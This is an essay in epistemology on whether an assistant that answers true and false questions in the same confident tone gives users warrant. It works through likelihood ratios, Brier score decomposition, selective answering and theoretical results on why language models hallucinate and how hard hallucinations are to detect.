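# Credence and warrant when an instrument cannot tell its true outputs from its false ones

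## Credence, warrant and the argument under test

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what makes a belief reasonable. Many beliefs rest on instruments, which here means any devices or systems whose outputs people use as grounds for belief. Examples include a thermometer and a language model, which is a computer program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and answers questions in fluent prose.

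A language model can give true and false answers in the same form and tone, just as a broken thermometer can show the same figure as a working one. A person who accepts such an answer usually becomes more confident of it but, according to one sceptical view, no better justified in believing it. Testing that view requires care with the words "credence" and "warrant", because philosophers use "warrant" in at least two incompatible ways and recent work on AI has added a third.

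### Credence and outright belief

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (full confidence that it is false) to 1 (full confidence that it is true). In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Jackson (2020) puts her own credence that 1 + 1 = 2 at about 0.9999 and her credence that tomorrow will be sunny at about 0.9.

She also believes both things outright. Outright belief is coarser than credence, since a person can only believe a proposition, disbelieve it, or withhold judgment. Philosophers disagree about how the two attitudes are related. Some reduce belief to credence above a threshold. Others reduce credence to belief, so that a credence of 0.9 in rain is just a belief that the probability of rain is 0.9. Dualists hold that people have both attitudes and that neither reduces to the other.

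A parallel dispute concerns what people ought to believe. The Lockean thesis, in its traditional form, is that a person ought to believe a proposition exactly when a high credence in it is rational. Jackson reports an apparent counterexample from Lara Buchak. Someone leaves a phone in a seminar room with two people, Jake and Barbara, and returns to find it stolen. If men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, and the owner knows nothing else relevant, the owner's credence that Jake did it should be about 0.91. Buchak and many others nonetheless think the owner should not believe that Jake did it, because none of the evidence is about Jake in particular. If they are right, high confidence in an instrument's output may be rational even when one ought not to believe the output outright.

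The difference between belief and credence also affects what makes each justified. Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, points out that credences, unlike beliefs, are generally neither true nor false. A standard that counts a person's true beliefs against the false ones must therefore be changed before it can apply to credences.

### Three uses of "warrant"

In *Warrant: The Sober Truth*, Alvin Plantinga defines warrant as the quality or quantity "enough of which distinguishes knowledge from mere true belief". If a climber believes, against the forecast, that tomorrow will be sunny because she badly wants good weather, her belief may turn out to be true, but she did not know it. On Plantinga's theory, a belief has warrant when the believer's faculties are working properly, in the sort of environment that suits them, and according to a design plan that aims at truth and has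 a high probability of reaching it. When a belief meets these conditions, its degree of warrant depends on how firmly the person holds it.

Tyler Burge uses "warrant" in a wider sense. In Burge's *Entitlement* (2020), a belief is warranted when it comes from a competence that is working well and that reliably tends to produce true beliefs of that type, given the information the person has. A warranted belief can still be false. A perceptual system may work as well as it possibly could and still be misled by its situation, which Burge calls brute error. Warrant comes in two kinds, justification and entitlement. Justification is warrant whose force comes at least partly from a reason, meaning a proposition in the person's psychology that supports the belief. Entitlement is warrant without any reason, and Burge's main example is ordinary perceptual belief. A small child who sees a ball can be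 warranted in believing that a ball is there without having an argument for it.

Burge also has an example that resembles reliance on an instrument. A person knows that nine-tenths of the balls in a bowl are red, and believes that the first ball drawn will be red. On Burge's account this belief is warranted, but even if it is true it may not be knowledge.

The two uses give different verdicts on such cases. Graham (2019), who follows Burge, complains in *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?* that Plantinga's use rules out warranted false beliefs and warranted true beliefs that fall short of knowledge. That complaint fits the full degree of warrant that knowledge requires, but it fits less well with Plantinga's remark in a footnote that a belief may fall short of that degree and still have some warrant.

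In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) adapt Plantinga's term from beliefs to recommendations, for cases in which a language model recommends one of two options and nobody has an answer key. They grade a recommendation by how much the question can change before the model switches its choice. They first repeat the same question, then reorder or reword the options, then add detail to the situation, and finally move to broader or related situations. A recommendation gets the grade "No Warrant" if the model switches under repetition or rewording, and "Strong Warrant" if it never switches. Across 100 prompts, higher grades were associated with more agreement among independent human judges for all seven models, and the association was significant for six.

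Agreement among judges does not guarantee truth, and a model that gave the same bad advice under every variation would receive the top grade. Vardi and Sedoc do not assume that the grades match the underlying warrant perfectly. They also point out that a model's stated confidence cannot establish warrant by itself, since a model may express high confidence and then reverse its recommendation on the next run. This point also applies to factual answers.

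In what follows, "warrant" means whatever makes a belief, or a given degree of confidence, epistemically proper. This is close to Burge's sense, but he reserves the word for support strong enough for belief and calls anything weaker mere epistemic support. Here it also covers weaker support, such as the support that makes a credence of 0.6 proper when 0.9 would be too high. "Knowledge-level warrant" refers to Plantinga's notion, which is warrant of the amount or kind that turns a true belief into knowledge. The distinction matters because showing that someone who relies on an instrument lacks knowledge-level warrant does not show that the instrument left their warrant unchanged.

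### Internalism and externalism

Theories of warrant also differ on whether the believer must have access to what makes the belief proper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* separates a debate about knowledge from one about justification, which is more relevant to credence and warrant. Internalists about justification hold that it depends on things internal to the thinker. *Internalism, Externalism, and Accessibilism*, following Richard Feldman and Earl Conee, distinguishes two versions of this view. Accessibilists hold that the person must be able to become aware of what justifies the belief, while mentalists hold that the justifying factors must lie within the thinker. Externalists hold that justification can depend on facts outside the thinker's perspective, such as how often a way of forming beliefs actually leads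 to truth.

The standard test case is a person whom an evil demon deceives about everything, but whose experiences exactly match an ordinary perceiver's. Internalists say the victim's beliefs are as well justified as the ordinary perceiver's, since everything is the same from the inside. A simple reliabilist, who ties warrant to the actual reliability of the process that produced the belief, says the victim's beliefs have no warrant. Burge also requires reliability, but only in normal conditions, so on his account the victim keeps the warrant even though the beliefs are false. He also holds that a person can have an entitlement without being able to specify any part of it.

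### The assistant and the thousand questions

Suppose a user asks an assistant built on a language model 1,000 factual questions. The assistant answers every one in the same even tone and never hedges. Of its answers, 800 are true and 200 are false, so its accuracy on these questions is 0.8. Reading each answer raises the user's credence in it to 0.97.

Someone who holds 1,000 propositions with credence 0.97 should expect about 30 of them to be false. In fact 200 are false, nearly seven times as many. In statistical terms, the user's confidence is badly calibrated because it does not match the share of answers that are true. The assistant's tone also provides no separation, because the assistant sounds no more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

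How much of that 0.97 does the user have warrant for? One might say all of it, because each answer was clear and she had no particular reason to doubt it. One might say 0.8, the assistant's accuracy, and treat the other 0.17 as excess. Or one might say that she has warrant only for the credence she had before she asked, and that the answer added nothing. Burge's own principle, that a belief should be held at a strength appropriate to its support, makes this a fair question but doesn't settle it, because people can disagree about what the support is.

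The person who draws a ball from the bowl knows what proportion are red, but the assistant's user may not know that 800 of its answers are true, even though a researcher with an answer key could count them. Anyone who says the user's credence should be 0.8 therefore has to explain how a proportion she has never seen can determine how confident she ought to be. This is easier for an externalist to explain than for an internalist.

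### The strong claim as an argument

The strong claim is that receiving the assistant's answers increases the user's credence without increasing their warrant. The following steps reconstruct the argument for it.

1. True and false outputs carry no mark that distinguishes them.
2. The user's credence rises on receiving an output.
3. A ground that would look the same if the output were false gives the output no support.
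4. So the user's credence rises and her warrant does not.

Premise 1 describes the instrument, and the example satisfies it by construction, since the tone is the same throughout. Premise 2 is a claim about psychology, which the example also builds in. The step to (4) depends on the assumption that the output is the user's only new ground. If she also looked the answer up in an encyclopedia, she would have a second ground, to which the argument would not apply.

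The argument depends mainly on premise 3, a general principle about support. If it holds, it applies to thermometers and eyewitnesses as much as to language models. Part of its appeal comes from cases like one that Plantinga takes from Bertrand Russell. A man glances at a clock and correctly believes that it is 3:43, but the clock stopped exactly twenty-four hours earlier. The man does not know the time, and Plantinga attributes this to a lack of resolution, because a quick glance cannot distinguish a running clock from a stopped one. Watching for ten minutes would have shown him that the clock had stopped. Plantinga says the same of someone across the street who sees Paul leave his house, unaware that Paul's look-alike brother Peter is staying there.

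Robert Nozick proposed a related test in 1981, in work that Vardi and Sedoc cite among the sources of their own account. He asks whether a person would stop believing a proposition in nearby circumstances where it was false. The man with the stopped clock fails this test because he would have read 3:43 off the dial at any hour. But Plantinga and Nozick are both asking what knowledge requires, while Premise 3 concerns any amount of support, so it is a stronger principle than the verdict on the clock. Someone can accept that the man does not know the time without accepting that his glance gave him no warrant.

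The phrase "would look the same" is also ambiguous. It may mean that a false answer would have come in the same confident tone as a true one, or that the assistant would have given this very answer even if the facts had been different. If a user asks which of two rivers is longer and the assistant names the first, she can infer from Premise 1 that a wrong answer would have sounded just as confident. She cannot infer from it whether the assistant would still have named the first river if the second had been longer.

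### Two failures behind the claim

The strong claim is plausible partly because it conflates two problems a user can have with an instrument. First, nothing in an output may show whether it is wrong. Second, the user may be unable to inspect the instrument's reliability, its tendency to yield truths in the conditions in which she uses it. One possible cause of the second problem is opacity, a user's inability to know all the steps in a process that bear on whether its output is justified. Another possible cause, and a much more ordinary one, is that she has never seen a record of the results.

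Either failure can occur without the other. A patient whose medical test has a well-founded error rate can know how often such tests go wrong but have no way to tell whether this one did. Conversely, an assistant might label its answers "sure" or "unsure" and be right nearly every time it writes "sure", while a new user has no evidence that the labels are reliable.

The running example has both failures unless someone gives the user the tally. If a researcher tells her that 800 of the 1,000 answers are true, she learns the assistant's accuracy on these questions but still cannot pick out the 200 false ones. If the assistant instead starts hedging on exactly those 200, the signal exists, but she does not yet know that she can rely on it. Premise 1 is only about the missing signal. The user's ignorance of the track record is not part of any of the four steps, though it may be a large part of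 why the conclusion sounds right.

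## What it means to separate true outputs from false ones

An instrument can have any one of accuracy, calibration and separation without the other two. Accuracy is the share of its outputs that are true, over a stated set of questions. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches the share of outputs at that confidence that are true. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains on 60% of those days. Separation is how well a signal that comes with each output ranks the true outputs above the false ones. The signal might be a percentage, a label such as "sure" or "unsure", or a tone.

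Statisticians often measure separation by the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of true outputs above a cutoff on the signal against the share of false outputs above it, for every possible cutoff. Hanley and McNeil explain in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that, for a medical test, the area is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. For an assistant, it is the probability that a randomly chosen true answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen false one, counting a tie as half. An area of 1 means that the signal ranks every true answer above every false one, and an area of 0.5 is no better than chance. The assistant that answered 1,000 questions in one even tone produces a tie for every pair, so its area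 is exactly 0.5, even though 800 of its answers are true.

### Whether an unmarked answer can be evidence

According to premise 3 of the argument for the strong claim, a ground that would look the same if the output were false gives the output no support. In probability theory, evidence supports a proposition if it is more likely when the proposition is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and a user applies Bayes' theorem by multiplying her prior odds by it.

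Suppose a user asks an assistant which of two rivers is longer, and the assistant is right 80% of the time whichever river is longer. The probability that it names the first river is 0.8 if the first is longer and 0.2 if the second is, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. If the assistant names the first river, a user who began with a credence of 0.5 that it is longer (odds of 1 to 1) should move to 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1).

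The evidence in this calculation is that the assistant named the first river when it could have named the second. The calculation does not use the assistant's tone, and the answer counts as evidence even if it carries no sign that it is true.

How much the user should change her credence depends on the credence she started with. If she had good reason to think the first river was shorter, and gave a credence of only 0.05 to its being longer, her odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a credence of about 0.17. Her credence has more than tripled, but the answer is still probably false. Doctors see the same effect when they screen for rare diseases. According to the manual for MedCalc, a statistics program used in medicine, a test's likelihood ratios do not depend on how common the disease is, but the probability that a positive result is correct depends heavily on it.

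An assistant that is right half the time on such questions has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its answers should not change anyone's credence. An assistant that is right only 20% of the time has a likelihood ratio of one quarter, and a user who knows this should lower their credence in its answer from 0.5 to 0.2. An instrument that is usually wrong can therefore be quite informative.

An unmarked answer can give much more support when a question has more than two possible answers, as most do. Suppose a user has no idea which of 100 authors wrote a certain line, so she gives each a probability of 0.01. The assistant is right 80% of the time, and its errors fall evenly on the other 99 names. The probability that it names a particular wrong author is 0.2 / 99, or about 0.002. The likelihood ratio is therefore 396, and the user's credence in the named author should rise from 0.01 to 0.8. If she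 had given that author a probability of 0.001, her credence should rise to about 0.28. An assistant with an accuracy of just 0.2 would still raise the named author's probability twentyfold, from 0.01 to 0.2, but its answer would be more likely false than true.

The result changes if the errors cluster. Suppose the assistant, whenever it is wrong, names the most famous of the 100 authors. If she did write the line, it wrongly names someone else. Over 1,000 such questions, with each author equally likely to be the right answer, the assistant would name the famous author about 206 times and be right in 8 of them. It would name someone else about 794 times and be right in 792. Its accuracy is still 0.8 and its tone is still even, but a user who knew of this pattern could use the name itself to judge whether the answer was likely to be true, and should give the famous name a credence of about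 0.04 and any other name a credence above 0.99.

These cases separate two readings of "would look the same". If it means that a false answer would have come in the same tone, premise 3 is false, because the river answer has a likelihood ratio of 4 and no special tone. If it means that the same answer would have been just as likely had it been false, premise 3 is true, because the likelihood ratio is then 1. But the argument then needs more than premise 1, which concerns only the marks that outputs carry. The stopped clock meets this stronger condition, but an assistant that is right 80% of the time on yes-no questions does not.

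Psychologists who study metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking, already make this distinction. *Measuring metacognitive performance* distinguishes the ordinary ROC curve, which shows how well a person's responses track the world, from a "type 2" curve, which compares the person's confidence when right and when wrong. On yes-no questions with symmetric errors, the even-toned assistant has an ordinary area of 0.8 and a type 2 area of 0.5. The strong claim is based on the type 2 area, but it would follow only if the ordinary area were also 0.5.

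### Scoring a credence

The missing signal still has a cost. To measure it one needs a way of grading credences, and the usual one comes from weather forecasting. For each answer, take the user's credence that the answer is true, subtract 1 if it is true or 0 if it is false, and square the result. The average over all the answers is the Brier score, and lower is better. (The original score in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds up the errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it comes out twice as large.)

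In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts. Computing them requires grouping the answers by the credence the user gives them. In the notation below, N is the total number of answers, n the number in a group, c the user's credence in each answer in that group, f the share of the group that is true, and a the share of all answers that are true. The sums run over the groups.

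Brier score = Σ (n/N)(c − f)² − Σ (n/N)(f − a)² + a(1 − a)

The term Σ (n/N)(c − f)² measures how far credences depart from actual shares. Murphy calls it "reliability", which is confusing because a high value is bad and the word usually means a tendency to yield truths. "Calibration error" is clearer. The term Σ (n/N)(f − a)² is resolution, which measures how much the groups differ in their share of truths. It lowers the score. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* points out that if every group has the same share, the credences cannot distinguish likelier cases from less likely ones, and resolution is zero. The remaining term, a(1 − a), is uncertainty, which depends only on the overall share of truths, or base rate. For rain forecasts, the base rate is how often it rains, and for the truth of an assistant's answers, it is the assistant's accuracy.

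Resolution and the area under the type 2 curve both reflect separation, but the area depends only on the ranking of answers, while resolution also depends on how far apart the groups are and how many answers each contains.

The user in the running example gives every answer a credence of 0.97. All her answers fall into one group, so resolution is zero. Uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and her calibration error is the square of 0.17, or about 0.029. Her Brier score is the sum of these two, about 0.189. If she gave every answer a credence of 0.8 instead, her calibration error would be zero and her Brier score would be 0.16.

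No other constant credence does as well as the base rate. In *External Correspondence*, Yates (1982) shows that someone who gives the same credence c every time scores a(1 − a) + (c − a)², where a is the base rate, so the score is lowest when c equals a. Brier had already given forecasters the same advice. In his example it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and a forecaster with no skill at telling one occasion from another should have put down 0.3 each time. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he expects to beat the system by stating only certainties when his skill does not justify them.

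The rule also creates a problem for the strong claim. Suppose the 1,000 questions are yes-no questions on which the user starts at 0.5, and she follows the strong claim by staying at 0.5 whatever the instrument's output. Her score is 0.16 + 0.09, or 0.25, which is worse than the 0.189 of the user who believes nearly everything. On these questions, ignoring an instrument that is right 80% of the time is a bigger mistake than trusting it too much.

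### Two assistants with the same accuracy

Suppose two assistants answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 800 right. The plain assistant gives no indication of confidence. The labelling assistant marks 600 answers "sure", of which 588 (98%) are true, and 400 "unsure", of which 212 (53%) are true.

The two assistants are equally accurate. A user who knows these figures should give every answer from the plain assistant a credence of 0.8, but with the labelling assistant she can give 0.98 to the "sure" answers and 0.53 to the "unsure" ones. The table shows the scores for several ways of using the two assistants, with the area under the type 2 curve in the last column.

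| Assistant and credences | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 0.97 for every answer | 0.029 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.189 | 0.5 |
| Plain, 0.80 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| Plain, 0.50 for every answer | 0.090 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| Labelling, 0.98 for "sure" and 0.53 for "unsure" | 0 | 0.049 | 0.16 | 0.111 | 0.84 |
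| Labelling, 0.70 for "sure" and 0.60 for "unsure" | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.16 | 0.160 | 0.84 |

The labels lower the best available score from 0.16 to about 0.111, and all of that gain is resolution. The area rises from 0.5 to about 0.84. If we draw a true answer and a false answer at random, the true one has the better label about 69% of the time, the two have the same label about 29% of the time, and the false one has the better label in the few remaining cases.

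In the bottom row, the user has the same labels but adjusts her credence too little in response to them. She gives 0.70 to answers that are nearly always right and 0.60 to answers that are right about half the time. The labels separate true answers from false ones as well as before, but she scores no better than a sensible user of the plain assistant because her credences are poorly calibrated.

Anyone with a record of past results can repair that mistake by replacing 0.70 with 0.98 and 0.60 with 0.53. This kind of repair can't help with the plain assistant, because its record doesn't divide its 1,000 answers into groups. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, prove the point for any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating her real probability. They split the score into a calibration part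 and a refinement part, which serves the same purpose as resolution. Someone who has only the forecaster's predictions and the record can bring the calibration part to its best value, but the refinement part stays the same. Zhu and Ebert give weather forecasters the same practical lesson.

Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of skill. DeGroot and Fienberg give the example of a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning and is "well-calibrated but clearly useless" to anyone who already knows that frequency. Foster and Hart (2022) go further, arguing that a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small, so a test of expertise should use the Brier score instead. An assistant that ended each answer with "I am 80% sure" would be perfectly calibrated on the 1,000 questions but would not help anyone find the 200 errors. Unlike the forecaster,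 though, the assistant would still give the user new information, since its answer is what took the user from 0.5 to 0.8.

Brier scores can be compared fairly only if the uncertainty term is the same for both sides, as it is here. Yates imagines two diagnosticians, one who scores 0.13 on patients of whom 10% have the disease, and another who scores 0.23 on patients of whom 45% do. Always guessing the base rate would score 0.09 on the first group and about 0.248 on the second. So the first diagnostician did worse than a constant guess and the second did better, even though the first has the better score. The same caution applies to assistants tested on question sets that differ in difficulty.

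### Selective answering

Separation is most useful to someone who can decline an answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this "reject option" to work by Chow in 1970, who derived rules for balancing the loss from an error against the loss from rejecting a case. Current work describes this tradeoff using coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

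If a user of the labelling assistant accepts only the "sure" answers, her coverage is 0.6 and her selective risk is 0.02. A user of the plain assistant can also discard 400 answers, but she can't tell which are false, so on average a fifth of the remaining 600 will be false. Discarding answers lowers her coverage without lowering her expected risk. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) notes that the gain from abstaining depends on how well the confidence signal ranks cases by their likelihood of being correct.

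Whether abstaining is better than answering also depends on how bad an error is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a measure in which a correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer scores −τ, and an abstention scores 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right exceeds τ. The average score over all questions is coverage × (1 − risk − τ).

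Suppose the stakes are high and τ is 0.9. The plain assistant's answers are worth 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 each on average, so the best policy is to ignore them and earn zero. The labelling assistant's "sure" answers earn 0.6 × (0.98 − 0.9), or 0.048 per question asked, because over 1,000 questions 588 gains of 0.1 outweigh 12 losses of 0.9. If errors matter less and τ is 0.5, accepting every answer from either assistant earns 0.3 per question, while accepting only the "sure" ones earns 0.288. The user should then accept every answer whatever its label, since even those not labelled "sure" have a 53% chance of being right.

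Labels can therefore be useless for a particular decision, but they never leave a user worse off if she is free to ignore them. By ignoring them, she gets what the plain assistant would have given her, whereas a user of the plain assistant cannot recover the labels. In DeGroot and Fienberg's terms, the labelling assistant is more refined. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, states the general result that if two experts are well calibrated and one is at least as refined as the other, a person choosing which prediction to learn should prefer the more refined expert's, whatever decision she has to make. He adds that many pairs of experts cannot be ranked this way, because each may be sharper on different cases.

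Real systems fall between the plain assistant and the labelling assistant, and they vary a good deal in how well their signals separate true outputs from false ones. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), the language model Qwen got 43.9% of a set of English medical questions wrong, but only 9.8% of the fifth where its confidence was highest. For another model, Jais, keeping only the most confident fifth lowered the error rate only from 63.1% to 44.8%.

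### The base-rate ceiling

The assistant in the running example gives no signal, so its user is in the same position as a user of the plain assistant. If she knows that its accuracy is 0.8 and knows nothing else relevant to the question, its answer warrants a credence of 0.8. If she began at 0.5, or at 0.01, the answer has increased her warrant, and the strong claim is false of her. But her actual credence is 0.97, which is 0.17 higher than the answer warrants. When an instrument doesn't separate its true outputs from its false ones, no single answer can justify a credence above the base rate of true outputs.

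She scores worse overall with a confidence of 0.97 in every answer than with 0.8, even though most of her answers are true. The higher confidence lowers her squared error from 0.04 to 0.0009 on each of the 800 true answers but raises it from 0.64 to 0.94 on each of the 200 false ones, so the total losses are nearly twice the gains. She would score better if she could raise her confidence only in the true answers, but to do that she would have to know which they were.

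The ceiling also affects what she may believe outright. On the Lockean thesis, belief is proper when rational credence is above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, none of the plain assistant's answers would give her a proper belief, although four in five are true. The labelling assistant, which is equally accurate, would give her 600 proper beliefs per thousand questions, 12 of them false.

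Evidence about the particular question can move the proper credence above or below 0.8. A user who had good independent grounds for a credence of 0.95 that the first river is longer should go to about 0.99 when the assistant agrees, and the user who started at 0.05 should go only to 0.17. The subject of the question can also be evidence. If half of the 1,000 questions were about history, with 95% of the answers right, and half were about medicine, with 65% right, the overall accuracy would still be 0.8, but a user who knew the breakdown should not give 0.8 to any of the answers. Knowing which subject she had asked about would give her a signal that the assistant did not provide.

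The other assumption is that she knows the assistant's accuracy. Someone who has never seen the tally has to spread her credence over the accuracies the assistant might have, instead of putting 0.8 into Bayes' theorem.

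## How far language models can tell their true answers from their false ones

Premise 1 is true by construction in the running example, since no mark distinguishes the assistant's true answers from its false ones. Whether it is true of real language models depends on what counts as a mark. A user normally sees only the text of an answer. The developer can also look up the probability the model gave each word, record the activity inside the network, and ask the question again to see what else the model might have answered. Any of these could differ between true and false answers even when the tone does not.

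### Why trained models make errors

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to pretraining, when a model learns to assign probabilities to text from a very large body of writing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restates the result and adds an experiment. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

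"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares producing true statements with a simpler task called Is-It-Valid. Every plausible statement is either valid or an error, and the task is to say which. Half the time the statement is a valid one from the training text, and half the time it is an error, with every error equally likely. Any pretrained model can be used as a classifier for this task. If there are E possible errors, the classifier labels a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and an error otherwise.

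The theorem connects the model's performance on this task to the errors it makes when it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false. The misclassification rate is the share of Is-It-Valid draws that the cutoff misclassifies. V is the number of valid statements and E the number of false ones, so V/E is small when false statements far outnumber valid ones. The calibration gap, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their share of the training distribution. When the model answers questions, V becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question, and E the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

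Suppose, for example, that a model has learned the right birthday for half of the people it will be asked about, and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for the others. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", although the training text always gives a date. For the people whose birthdays the model has not learned, every date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364. The cutoff classifies their real birthdays as errors, along with the wrong dates. Those real birthdays are half of the valid draws and a quarter of all draws, so the misclassification rate is 0.25. The calibration gap is zero, because the learned dates account for half of the model's probability and half of the training distribution. The bound on the error rate is 0.5 − 2/364, or about 0.495, and the actual rate is about 0.499.

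The proof treats the cutoff's two possible mistakes separately. If the cutoff accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/E, more than twice the statement's weight in the test. If the cutoff rejects true statements, a calibrated model must still put as much probability below the cutoff as the training text does. The few valid statements there can account for only a little of that probability, so most of it falls on errors.

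Suppose the same model answers "I don't know" whenever it has not learned the date. Its error rate falls to zero and its misclassification rate stays at 0.25, but its calibration gap rises to 0.5, because half of its probability goes to an answer that the training text never gives. The lower bound on the error rate then falls below zero, so it no longer excludes any error rate. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models straight from pretraining. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else.

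Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once is an estimate of how much the training text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since every capital appears many times.

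The exact theorem is weaker than the 20% figure suggests. Its bound also subtracts 2/E, the calibration gap δ, and a term for chance variation, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With no calibration gap, the guaranteed minimum error rate falls from 20% to about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion. The bound guarantees nothing on yes-no questions, because V/E is at least 1. A separate theorem covers multiple choice. For two options, it shows only that the error rate is at least the lowest misclassification rate that any cutoff on a model of that type could achieve.

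The Is-It-Valid result does not support premise 1, because its misclassification rate compares true statements with errors drawn at random, while premise 1 compares the true and false answers that the model itself gives. In the birthday example, the model is wrong about half the time, yet it gives each date it has learned a probability of 1 and each date it guesses a probability of 1/365. Anyone who could see those probabilities could pick out nearly all the errors, so the area under the curve for this signal is almost 1. The theorem explains why a model errs, and it can hold even when a signal separates the model's errors from its true answers almost perfectly.

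In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 work, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". It assumes error-free training text and says that real text would make matters worse. The bound covers pretraining, but a deployed assistant has had further training and may search the web or run code before it answers. The theorem does not estimate how often such a system is wrong.

### Why grading rewards guessing

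The further training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" where it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They reviewed ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that might give partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" could score lower than a passable answer with factual errors.

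Results from two 2025 OpenAI models illustrate the incentive to guess rather than decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors as GPT-5-mini.

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. If the developer wants a model to answer only when its probability of being right, p, is above a threshold t, a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the abstention measure described earlier, with t in place of τ and every score divided by 1 − t, so answering again has a positive expected score only when p is above t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty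 is 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2, and the 2026 version has 3). The expected score for answering is then p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is −0.6 at p = 0.6 and 0.6 at p = 0.9.

With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, o4-mini's answers would average about −2.1 points per question and GPT-5-mini's about −0.46. Both models would have done better by abstaining every time, which scores zero, though neither had been told about a penalty. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told them the penalty. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to avoid scoring below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

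This is good evidence that the models' decisions to answer did not match their chances of being right, but weaker evidence that grading is the cause. The experiment only changed the instructions given to models that were already trained. Nobody trained a model under the new grading to see whether it would guess less.

The incentive argument also applies to systems with tools, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. But neither part of the theory measures how well a tool would help a system catch its own mistakes.

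### What a detector needs to learn from

Another theoretical result concerns a separate program that checks a model for errors. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, imagine a list of possible worlds, each of which fixes which statements are true. The detector is not told which world is the actual one. It receives true statements one at a time. An adversary chooses the order, but every truth eventually appears. The detector can also check whether a given statement would be true in a given world, and whether the model would output it. After each step it must report whether the model ever outputs a falsehood. It succeeds if, from some point on, its reports are always correct.

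For most lists of worlds, no such detector exists. Suppose, for example, that only statement 1 is true in world 1, only statements 1 and 2 are true in world 2, and so on, and that every statement is true in one further world. The model outputs every statement. If the adversary keeps repeating statement 1, the detector must eventually declare that the model makes errors, because world 1 may be the actual one. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats both until the detector declares this again, and can continue this way forever. If every statement is true, the detector will have declared errors infinitely many times even though the model makes none.

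True statements alone never rule out a world in which more is true. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector given only true examples can learn to identify false statements exactly when it could work out from those examples which world is actual. Computer scientists have studied this second problem since the 1960s and know that it is unsolvable for most lists of possible worlds. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a mistaken example, though the theorem does not depend on it. The example uses worlds whose truths are the multiples of some number, but in that case the smallest number to appear eventually identifies the world.

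Detection becomes possible if the detector receives every statement, correctly labelled true or false. It can then flag a model as soon as it finds a statement labelled false that the model would output. It will eventually flag any model that makes errors, and it will never flag one that makes none.

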